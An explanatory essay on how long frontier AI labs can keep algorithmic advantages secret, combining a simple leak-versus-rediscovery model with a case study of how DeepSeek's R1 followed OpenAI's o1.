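Much of what a leading lab knows comes from failed experiments, most of which are never published. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studies the computing resources behind 36 published innovations and warns that his totals omit what researchers used on unsuccessful experiments and early exploration. A rival can rediscover these failures only by repeating the experiments in full.

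A rival that steals a lab's record of failed approaches doesn't have to rediscover all of those failures itself. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, only one works, and each takes two months to test. A rival that tests them one after another needs 11 months on average, or six if it already knows five of the dead ends. With five teams working in parallel, it needs three months on average without that knowledge and two with it, so the saving falls from five months to one. The knowledge helps most when a rival can't run many experiments at once. For such a rival, a list of failures may be more useful to steal than another small improvement.

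Some of this knowledge is also wrong. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of two standard rules for adjusting a model's numbers during training, the older stochastic gradient descent and the newer Adam. Researchers long believed that the older rule was inherently worse for transformers. Later experiments found only a very small difference with the right settings, although Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to make the older rule work on larger transformers when each step used more than 128 pieces of training data. A lab that records that a method doesn't work may have found only that it fails with the settings the lab tried. A rival that never saw the record might try other settings and succeed.

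### A bundle of many small gains

A lab's advantage may also come from dozens of modest improvements to its model design, data and software. Outsiders have little chance of finding exactly the same set, but they don't need to, because a few of the improvements usually provide most of the benefit. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5, and only a handful approached or exceeded 2.

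If a leading lab has eight improvements, one worth 2x, one worth 1.5x and six worth 1.1x each, and their gains multiply, together they are worth about 5.3x. A rival that finds only the two largest gets 3x, which cuts the leader's advantage to just under 1.8x. The lead shrinks quickly at first and then slowly, as the rival looks for the smaller improvements, which are hard to distinguish from chance variation between training runs. The rival will also find some gains that the leader missed. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself, though he cautions that developers tend to cite their own work.

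Limited compute does little to stop rivals from finding most of these gains. Gundlach and colleagues removed four improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer and found that, as compute grew, the modern and stripped-down versions improved at nearly the same rate. If a small gain is about the same at every scale, a rival can measure it on a small model and expect it to carry over to a large one.

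Software for large clusters may be harder for rivals to rediscover, because those without a large cluster may not even encounter the problems it solves. Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett studied used a negligible amount of calculation, often because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them can take a lot of hardware. One of them, ZeRO, divides the memory needed for training among many chips, and its developers needed a system as powerful as about 50 Nvidia H100s to test it.

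### A method that pays off only at large scale

The gain from some methods grows with compute. To see how, suppose that a model's avoidable error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. With an old method the error is aC^(−α), and with a new one it is bC^(−β), where β is larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute that the new method needs to match the old one, and dividing the old method's compute by that amount gives the multiplier:

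f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here k is a constant that depends on a, b and β. If α is three quarters of β, the exponent is one quarter, and every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the multiplier ten times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind. When they extend their results to 2023 training budgets, the move to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the correction to OpenAI's advice for 3.7, and everything else they include for 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

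Ho and colleagues analyzed published results and reached a different conclusion. They tested versions of their statistical model in which the exponents could change over time, and the estimated changes were tiny. A version in which changing exponents were the only kind of progress performed about as poorly as one with no progress at all. But they looked for gradual drift across hundreds of models, so they could have missed a single jump that Gundlach and colleagues' direct comparison of two designs would catch. The direct comparison is also limited, because it uses very small models and its large multipliers are sensitive to the exact exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a bias toward large scales as conclusively established, which seems too strong given this disagreement.

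If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the yearly progress that Aschenbrenner compounded was never secret. They consider a series of transformers that share one modern design but are trained with exponentially more compute each year. The series gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against the design that transformers replaced, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The apparent progress comes from training a known design with more compute, so a rival needs only enough chips to get the same gain, and even the full recipe can't substitute for them.

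Compute may limit discovery as well. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. A lab with little compute would discard such a method. They don't identify a method that hurts small models but helps large ones, but it would be the hardest kind of secret for a rival with less compute to rediscover.

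Barnett's study gives some idea of how often innovation has required large experiments. He listed the pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models with unusually well documented training, and estimated the compute and hardware used for each original paper. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 1,500 times as much compute. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips could have produced about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

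The transformer, the most important case in both studies, is evidence against the idea that valuable methods can't be recognized without a large budget. Its advantage grew with scale but was already considerable in small experiments. Researchers with eight chips could tell that the method was valuable, though not how large its advantage would become.

Barnett's sample has a gap much like the one in Ogburn and Thomas's list, because it contains only innovations that somebody published and that open developers then used. It can't include a method that OpenAI or Google found through huge experiments and never disclosed. He also counts only the first experiments, not the later and often much larger ones that confirmed an innovation at scale. The amount of calculation required has also grown about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a meaningful amount. If the trends continue to 2028,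 Barnett expects the median innovation to require about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which those chips could perform in 12 days at full speed. The chips would cost $20 million to $25 million at the 2024 price. That is a barrier for a university group but not for a large Chinese company, unless export controls keep the company from getting the chips.

How much a compute-poor rival would gain by stealing a large-scale method depends on how large a training run it can do afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that an improvement that doesn't depend on scale adds the same amount of capability at every training budget, while one that does may add more at larger budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme model in which better algorithms add nothing beyond the point that the available compute can support. In that model, a rival already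 at its compute limit would gain nothing from the theft until it acquired more chips.

A stolen training recipe would most help a rival that has enough compute for one large training run but not for the many large experiments needed to work out what to put into it. Chinese labs with limited access to chips could well be in that position. The recipe would replace those experiments, and it could save the labs much more time than the few months it takes to copy a compact idea.

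## A simple model of how much time security can buy

How much security helps depends on whether a secret would leak before a rival found it anyway. The model below, which is original to this reference, quantifies this using invented inputs. It shows how the quantities depend on one another, but not how long real leads last.

### One secret

Suppose a lab has one secret and one rival. The secret leaks at rate h, through theft or through staff who talk or leave. The rival works out the secret for itself at rate r, through its own research or by studying the lab's product. Security can lower h but not r.

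Suppose a leak comes every 6 months on average and a rediscovery every 12. A year then brings two leaks and one rediscovery on average. Any of the three would end the lead, so the lead lasts about a third of a year. In general, if both rates stay constant and don't affect each other,

expected lead = 1/(h + r)

With h = 1/6 and r = 1/12 per month, this gives an expected lead of 4 months. Perfect security makes h zero and raises the expected lead to 1/r, or 12 months. If the rival would rediscover the method in 5 months on average, perfect security raises the expected lead only from 2.7 months to 5.

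The table gives the expected lead in months, assuming leaks come every 6 months before security is tightened. The last column is for a secret that is very hard to rediscover.

| Leaks that security stops | Rediscovery every 5 months | Rediscovery every 12 months | Rediscovery every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Half | 3.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 4.6 | 10 | 22.5 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 36 |

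Without extra security, all three secrets last about three to five months. A lab that keeps losing its leads that quickly can't tell from that speed alone whether better security would extend them by two months or two and a half years.

Stopping the last leaks also adds more time than stopping the first. When rediscovery takes 12 months, stopping half the leaks adds two months and stopping the other half adds six more, because one open route is enough to lose a secret. A lab that secures its servers but lets its staff talk freely may pay for much of the security but get the smaller part of the benefit.

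Perfect security multiplies the expected lead by 1 + h/r, so the dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics is largely about the ratio of the leak rate, h, to the rediscovery rate, r. If leaks are ten times as frequent as rediscoveries, ending leaks makes the lead eleven times as long, and if the two are equally frequent, it doubles the lead.

All these figures are averages, and most secrets last less time than the average. With a constant rate of loss and an expected lead of 12 months, half of all secrets are lost within 8.3 months, while about one in seven lasts more than two years.

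### The number of people who know

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how long conspiracies can stay hidden, assuming a constant leak rate. Each of N people has a small chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, and one exposure is enough. The yearly leak rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when p is small. Halving the number of people who know a secret therefore roughly halves the leak rate.

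Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals. The lowest value, about 4 in a million, came from the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which lasted about six years and was known to at most 30,000 people. The highest, 245 in a million, came from flawed forensic work at the FBI, which 500 people knew about for six years. If 1,000 people at a lab knew a secret and it leaked every 6 months, p would be 2,000 in a million, about eight times Grimes's highest estimate.

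Such a difference is plausible because exposing a scandal usually takes a decision to blow the whistle, whereas a researcher can give away a method by changing jobs or chatting at a party. Grimes also used generous head counts, which lower the estimates of p, and left out exposure by outsiders such as hackers. The estimates therefore don't carry over to AI labs, but the dependence on N should.

Suppose all of a lab's leaks come through people, and the lab cuts the number who know a secret from 1,000 to 50. Leaks then come every 120 months instead of every 6, and the expected lead rises from 4 months to 10.9, nearly the maximum of 12. This is the best case for Aschenbrenner's plan to guard a few dozen people. The plan helps less against hackers, who can take the code from a server no matter how few people have read it.

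The number of people who know the secret also tends to grow as more engineers apply the method. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) to the original paper points out that the simple formula holds only when this number is constant. Otherwise, one has to add up the changing leak rate over time. A secret that starts with 20 people and spreads to 500 is safest in its first months, when the lab has hardly begun to benefit from it.

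### Several labs with the same secret

If three labs know the method and each leaks it every 6 months on average, the rival needs a leak from only one of them. The expected lead is 1/(3h + r), or 1.7 months. Perfect security at one lab raises it to 2.4 months, at two labs to 4, and at all three to 12. The first lab to act adds less than a month to the shared lead and the third adds eight, so each lab has little reason to go first.

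Publication is worse, because one lab that publishes ends the lead for every lab that has the method. Suppose four other labs are looking for the method, each would need 12 months on average to find it, and all four would publish it. The first will succeed after 3 months on average, and then the rival has the method too, even if it has done no research and the original lab has leaked nothing. Labs that find the method and keep it secret don't shorten the lead this way unless it leaks from them.

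### A rival that needs ten secrets at once

A lead lasts longer if the rival can't use one piece without the others. Suppose it needs ten secrets, each with an expected lead of 4 months, and that it loses no time on one by pursuing the rest. With ten secrets at risk at once, the first reaches the rival after a tenth of 4 months on average. Nine are left, so the next takes a ninth of 4 months, and so on until the last one takes the full 4. The total is

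4 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 11.7 months

With perfect security and rediscovery every 12 months, the same sum gives 35 months. Security adds 23 of those months, compared with 8 for a single secret. This supports the idea that a lab can lengthen its lead by building one unpublished method on another.

But the rival gets the first five secrets in only 2.6 months on average, or 7.8 months with perfect security. The longer wait for all ten matters only if the rival needs all of them. If the secrets are separate improvements and a few provide most of the gain, the shorter times are better estimates of the delay.

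The calculation also assumes that secrets leak one at a time. A hacker who gets into the lab's main code repository may take all ten at once. If that happens every 6 months on average, the rival's average wait can't exceed 6 months, no matter how hard the secrets would be to find separately. Compartmentalization is therefore most valuable for methods that work only in combination, because it can force a thief to break in many times.

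### A steady flow of secrets

Real labs keep making discoveries while older ones spread, so the question is how far behind the follower stays. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of international agreements to pause AI development, models this gap. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion therefore helps a follower more when it is further behind, because it has more to copy.

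Gan's full model lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI systems improve. A simpler version with constant speeds is enough to show what security does. Measure progress in months of the leader's work at its normal speed, so that the leader's speed gL is 1. Let gB be the follower's speed from its own research alone, d the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G the gap. Each month the leader adds gL to the gap, the follower's research takes away gB, and diffusion takes away d × G:

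monthly change in the gap = gL − gB − dG

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

steady gap = (gL − gB)/d

Suppose the follower's own research is 70 percent as fast as the leader's and the gap is steady at 6 months. Each month, the follower makes 0.7 months of progress through its own research and gets the other 0.3 from the leader through diffusion. Then d = 0.3/6 = 0.05, so diffusion closes 5 percent of the gap each month.

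If security stops a third of diffusion, d falls to 0.033 and the steady gap rises to 9 months. If it stops all of it, there is no steady gap, and the leader pulls away by 0.3 months every month, or 3.6 months a year. The gap takes a long time to reach its new level, however:

| Diffusion that security stops | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Steady gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
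| A third | 7.0 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Half | 7.6 | 8.7 | 12 |
| 90 percent | 9.1 | 12.1 | 60 |
| All | 9.6 | 13.2 | none |

Stopping half of diffusion eventually doubles the gap, but adds only 1.6 months in the first year. Security can't recover what has already leaked and only slows the follower from then on, so a lab that expects a decisive contest within a year or two can't count on the eventual gaps in the last column.

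Aschenbrenner's tenfold advantage corresponds to a gap of 24 months at his rate of progress. If all diffusion stopped, a gap that starts at 6 months and grows by 0.3 months each month would take five years to reach 24 months.

In practice, a lab's security can prevent only part of diffusion. If theft and staff account for 40 percent of it, perfect security lowers d from 0.05 to 0.03 and raises the steady gap to 10 months. This 10-month maximum corresponds to the limit of 1/r for a single secret.

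### When a slowdown pays

Suppose security slows the leader by 10 percent, to a speed of 0.9, while the follower's own research continues at 0.7. The leader's margin over that research drops by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. If security stopped no leaks, the gap would shrink from 6 months to 4. To get back to 6 months, d would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.033. Security that slows the leader by 10 percent therefore widens the gap only if it cuts diffusion by more than a third.

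For any slowdown c, as a fraction of the leader's speed, the share of diffusion that security has to stop just to break even is

c × gL/(gL − gB)

When the gap is steady, the follower advances as fast as the leader, so (gL − gB)/gL is the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The break-even point is the slowdown divided by that share:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | 5 percent slowdown | 10 percent slowdown | 20 percent slowdown |
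|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50% | 100% | never pays |
| 30 percent | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 80 percent | 6% | 12.5% | 25% |

These figures measure the gap between the two developers in capability. Measured in calendar time, a 10 percent slowdown breaks even at a cut of 26 percent instead of 33, because the slower leader takes 6 months to make the progress that used to take 5.4. This strengthens the case for security if the goal is more months to prepare for each new capability, but not if the goal is for the leader to have much better systems than its rival on a given day.

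Situational Awareness compared 90 percent speed with the instant theft of everything, which in this model means an infinite d. But d must be finite if the follower is 6 months behind. With the inputs used here, the gap starts at 6 months with the leader at full speed. At 90 percent speed, it shrinks to 4 months if the security stops no diffusion, and grows by 2.4 months a year if the security stops all of it. Aschenbrenner's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on how much diffusion the security stops.

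The time security can buy also depends on how much the follower relies on diffusion, which nobody has measured. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that China is about 4 to 8 months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A follower that kept its present speed would close a 6-month gap in 6 months. If it would take 12, the follower must slow down considerably, presumably because it has less and less to copy.

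Gan turns this reasoning into a formula. With own research at speed gB and a gap of G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/gB) months

A catch-up time of 12 months then implies that diffusion provides 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is 4 months, 80 percent if it is 6, and 58 percent if it is 8. Cutting diffusion by only 11 to 17 percent would offset a 10 percent slowdown. The inputs invented above, in which diffusion provides 30 percent of progress and the break-even cut is 33 percent, imply a catch-up time of about 7 months. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year should therefore be considerably more favorable to security than those inputs would justify.

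But that estimate is a guess about something that has never happened, and the implied share is sensitive to it. Gan also describes the calibration as illustrative. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens the time a stopped leader stays ahead from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, to represent chip restrictions, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Neither result accounts for the measure's downsides for the leader.

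The 10 percent slowdown is also a guess. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that many people in the field strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. Researchers would wait for approval before running some experiments, see fewer results from other teams, and often be unable to use the newest models in their own work. The post gives no figure for the slowdown. If diffusion provided 30 percent of the follower's progress, security would have to stop two thirds of diffusion to break even with a 20 percent slowdown, and all of it with a 30 percent slowdown.

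A lab can, however, apply the same test to each security measure separately. With the same 30 percent share, a measure that slows research by 1 percent needs to stop only a little over 3 percent of diffusion to pass. Background checks or tighter access to one code repository could easily pass, even if moving the whole staff into secure rooms would fail.

### What the model leaves out

Both versions of the model assume the follower's own research speed is fixed, but a follower that can copy less might put more people on original work. Suppose security stops a third of diffusion, and the follower raises its own speed from 0.7 to 0.75. The steady gap is then 7.5 months instead of 9, so the gain from security is half what was expected.

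Leakage rates are unlikely to stay constant either. An intelligence service will try harder as the secrets become more valuable, and a product launch can suddenly make rediscovery easier. Diffusion may not be proportional to the gap if the follower lacks the chips to use what it learns.

Assuming a steady gap also means counting every month of lead as equally valuable, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the AI Futures Project would accept. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing AI development while working hard on security could leave the United States with a larger lead once systems become superhuman. Racing ahead with weak security could let China take those systems soon after American companies build them. On that view, a lab might accept a smaller lead now for better defenses later, and a slowdown that fails the break-even test this year could still be worthwhile.

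Automated research could change the numbers most. If AI systems doubled the leader's speed and left the follower's own research at 0.7, the gap would move toward (2 − 0.7)/0.05, or 26 months of progress at the old speed, which the leader would now cover in 13. A 15 percent cut in diffusion would then be enough to offset a 10 percent slowdown, instead of the 33 percent needed before. If the follower's research also doubled in speed, the lead in calendar time would return to 6 months and the required cut to 33 percent. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher could give the follower that speed at once, even if every training method stayed secret.

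## What the DeepSeek-R1 episode shows

The real case closest to the model began in September 2024, when OpenAI started selling a reasoning model without publishing how it had trained it. By January 2025 DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese lab, had built R1, a model of similar quality, and explained in detail how it worked. There is no comparison case in which OpenAI guarded the same method better, but the main dates and DeepSeek's method are public.

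### Four months or fourteen

In November 2023, press reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which could supposedly solve grade-school math problems. Later rumors called it Strawberry. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) identified that day as the rumored Strawberry. Users could read the model's answers but only a summary of its reasoning. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an analysis from early 2025, called the summary brief and possibly untrustworthy.

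| Date | Event | Time from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Press reports describe Q* | about 10 months before |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek shows R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days after |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI releases Kimi k1.5 | 130 days after |

R1 therefore came a little over four months after o1-preview and about fourteen months after the first reports of Q*. The longer interval is more useful for judging security, because a lab can hide what a method achieves only until it sells a product that uses it. OpenAI began selling one on September 12. The four months after that date measure how quickly a good team could build something it had already seen working. In the ten months before, rivals had only rumors, and none released a comparable model.

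OpenAI hasn't said when it first had a model as good as o1-preview, so neither count measures its lead exactly. If Q* could only do grade-school mathematics in November 2023, OpenAI reached o1-preview's level later, and fourteen months is too long. Four months, counted from o1-preview's release, is probably too short, because companies test models before they release them.

It is also unclear when DeepSeek caught up. The company claimed that R1-Lite-Preview already beat o1-preview on mathematics. A commenter in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) warned that competing models had often done well on tests and then disappointed in use. The commenter added that o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, which OpenAI was still training in September. OpenAI released the full model in December, less than seven weeks before R1. Second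 Thoughts reported an early consensus that R1 was mostly a little less capable than o1. By then OpenAI had also announced a successor, o3.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The company started with V3-Base, a conventional language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into an experimental model, R1-Zero.

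DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without giving it worked examples. It instructed the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and a program scored each attempt. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the correct one and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model received a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

To turn these scores into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had published in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

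advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. To help keep training stable, the algorithm caps how much each step can change the model and applies a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version.

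If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The base model has to be good enough to get some answers right by luck. At the start of training, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. If every problem were equally hard, a model with that success rate would have a 93 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The chance would be 15 percent for a model with a 1 percent success rate, and 1.6 percent for one with a 0.1 percent success rate. A lab with a much weaker base model could have known the whole method and gained little from it on problems this hard.

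R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Its score on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly rechecked its own work, although DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format.

GRPO reduced the computing resources this training needed but probably wasn't essential. The older standard algorithm, PPO, uses a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. GRPO compares finished attempts instead, so it doesn't need the second model. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO with the usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. A rival could therefore use the same basic idea without knowing which algorithm OpenAI had chosen.

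R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and another of its models rewrite them more clearly. It trained V3-Base on thousands of these rewritten solutions, then applied more reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It then trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and general examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

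These extra stages hardly changed the final mathematics score. The AIME score fell to 59 percent after the training on rewritten solutions, then recovered to 79.8 percent by the end, about two points above R1-Zero. But the score on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to general requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. Almost all the gain in mathematics came from one short idea, rewarding a strong base model for correct answers.

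### Theft and loose talk

There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method. Second Thoughts considered whether a rogue employee had leaked trade secrets and found nothing to support it. It also argued that DeepSeek clearly hadn't just copied OpenAI's work, because DeepSeek could hardly have faked such detailed papers. The papers show that DeepSeek understood the method and could run it without OpenAI's code, but not where the idea came from. Even if the idea had been stolen, it could have been passed on in a sentence, which would leave no trace in software that DeepSeek wrote itself.

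The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thought DeepSeek had benefited from insights behind o1 that probably leaked slowly through party conversations in San Francisco and other channels. In his view, replication is much easier for a team that knows roughly which direction to take and which dead ends to avoid, such as Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that game-playing programs like AlphaGo use to explore many possible next steps. He added that DeepSeek hadn't needed spies because it was good at filling in details by tinkering.

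Hendrycks didn't point to a particular conversation, and his own example, tree search, counts against his claim. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried tree search and failed to make it work well, so if anyone had warned DeepSeek, it either got the warning too late or ignored it.

The reports on Q* presumably came from OpenAI staff, but rivals could learn from them only that OpenAI was making progress on mathematics, not how to reproduce it. There is also no sign that DeepSeek acquired the knowledge by hiring people who had it. DeepSeek had a reputation for recruiting young people without conventional credentials, and Junxiao Song, the engineer who had proposed GRPO, was one of R1's core contributors.

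### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI didn't publish a recipe for o1, but it did share some information about the model's training and behavior. According to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, the launch materials included a blog post on the training method, posts on two models, a safety report and developer documentation. The blog post on training, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. On a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three members of the o1 team later discussed how the model backtracks when solving problems.

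A rival still had to work out the rewards, the data and the settings, but it now knew what kind of training to try and that putting more resources into it would improve results. Hendrycks thought that OpenAI's proof of concept helped rivals most, because it led other companies to form teams to replicate o1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in December 2024, writing that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works. He had an interest in making OpenAI's competitors look less impressive, but the timing supports his claim. Several companies released comparable models within about four months of o1's launch, after none had done so during ten months of rumors.

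### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also copied more directly, by using o1's outputs in breach of its terms, according to *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025). Second Thoughts repeated a rumor that DeepSeek had obtained o1's hidden reasoning, but stressed that nobody had substantiated it. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, said that one of his startups had found R1 making the same mistakes as o1. OpenAI didn't release its evidence, and models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes without copying each other.

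DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025). The company conceded that the base model, V3-Base, would have absorbed AI-generated text from the internet. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3-Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't include such answers on purpose.

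This denial is narrower than the allegation because it covers examples of reasoning but not necessarily the general examples that DeepSeek used in R1's later training. DeepSeek didn't publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders can't check.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples. But based on other labs' replication attempts, he thought DeepSeek's recipe probably worked well enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as anything a publication could offer.

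The replications are better evidence than the denial, but they show only that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's outputs, and it could still have used them. Many of the replicating labs also started with base models trained on web data containing a lot of AI-generated text. Science News notes that V3-Base may have been good at guessing partly because its training data included OpenAI outputs. In that case, OpenAI's earlier models helped make the reinforcement learning work, even if DeepSeek never saw o1's reasoning.

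### How independent the discovery was

DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve a mathematics model when it published GRPO, seven months before o1-preview came out. It was also comparing rewards for the final answer with rewards for each step. Hendrycks said that training language models to reason through reinforcement learning had been a clear direction for some time, and that DeepSeek's 2024 papers showed it was pursuing this. According to the podcast's introduction, many leading labs had long hoped to combine language models with AlphaGo's kind of learning.

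The important further step was finding that rewarding a model only for correct answers produces long, self-checking chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* credits two of the company's researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with demonstrating this. The date of their demonstration would largely settle whether DeepSeek made the discovery independently. If it came before o1's launch on September 12, 2024, DeepSeek had at most some rumors about Q* to guide it. If it came afterward, o1 may have prompted the discovery. Second Thoughts guessed that DeepSeek began serious work only after the launch, but it had no information about when the project started.

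Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, supported the case for independence when he wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen was one of the few people who could compare the two methods, and he was conceding something to a competitor. But he credited DeepSeek with only some of the ideas, and the paper could show him only that DeepSeek had them, not how it got them. His remark is also consistent with OpenAI's allegation, because DeepSeek could have found the training method itself and still have used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere.

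Kimi k1.5 is further evidence that the idea was within reach of other labs. Moonshot released it on the same day as R1, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* says that both models improved their reasoning through reinforcement learning, an approach o1 had pioneered. Google had also released an experimental reasoning model before R1. Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost every leading lab had an internal model at o1's level.

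The same-day releases of R1 and k1.5 resemble the multiple discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas collected, but the two models were not independent of o1. Both companies saw o1-preview on the same day, and they may have finished together because the work takes about four months. Both companies' success makes theft a less likely explanation. Theft would mean that both competitors stole the same method, or that one stole it and the other worked it out without stealing.

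Second Thoughts raises the question of why nobody had built such a model earlier if it was so easy. Better base models may be part of the answer. The method works only if the base model can already solve hard problems some of the time, and DeepSeek didn't release V3 until December 2024. Ogburn and Thomas would have called a capable base model a precondition. Once several labs had one, they could all make the discovery at about the same time, and a lab without one could have done little with OpenAI's secret.

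### The end of the secret

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it trained the model. Kambhampati said that by submitting its models to peer review, the company had "basically showed its hand." If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, as OpenAI had, labs that hadn't worked it out would still have had to discover it themselves.

Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to replicate the work, including the training data and complete recipe that DeepSeek hadn't released. Meyer reports that the project had a working version of GRPO by early February. Tunstall said that outsiders were already using the code to teach other models mathematics, in some cases almost from scratch. The Information reported that Meta set up several groups of researchers to analyze DeepSeek's models and improve Meta's own. In September, Sun said that almost all work that year on reinforcement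 learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

From January 2025, OpenAI could no longer protect the basic method by improving its own security. As in the model with several labs, once one lab published the method, every lab that had it lost its lead. DeepSeek also made it easier to copy from the product, because R1 showed users its full chain of thought. DeepSeek had already used R1's solutions to make much smaller models far better at reasoning, and Tunstall expected many companies to do the same.

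### Which security measures would have mattered

Protecting OpenAI's servers better or restricting access to its code would probably have changed nothing, unless DeepSeek carried out a theft that nobody has discovered. DeepSeek had its own base model, algorithm and training software.

Stricter rules on what staff could say might have helped a little by preventing the reports on Q* and talk at parties. If Hendrycks is right that a list of dead ends leaked, DeepSeek would otherwise have had to spend time exploring them. But it explored at least one of them anyway, and the delay would probably have been short because DeepSeek reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers, enough to try several approaches at once.

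OpenAI could also have said less at the launch. The product's minute of thinking before an answer would still have shown researchers that the thinking mattered, but not that reinforcement learning produced it. They would have guessed, since many already expected something of the kind, but they would have been less certain, and some might have spent months on tree search or on collecting human examples of reasoning.

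OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought partly to protect its competitive advantage, and what happened with R1 suggests that this made o1 harder to copy. People could train other models on R1's visible reasoning, whereas o1 gave them only answers and summaries. But hiding the reasoning didn't stop DeepSeek from developing the capability in a harder way. DeepSeek says it trained its model with rewards for correct answers, which were enough to produce reasoning.

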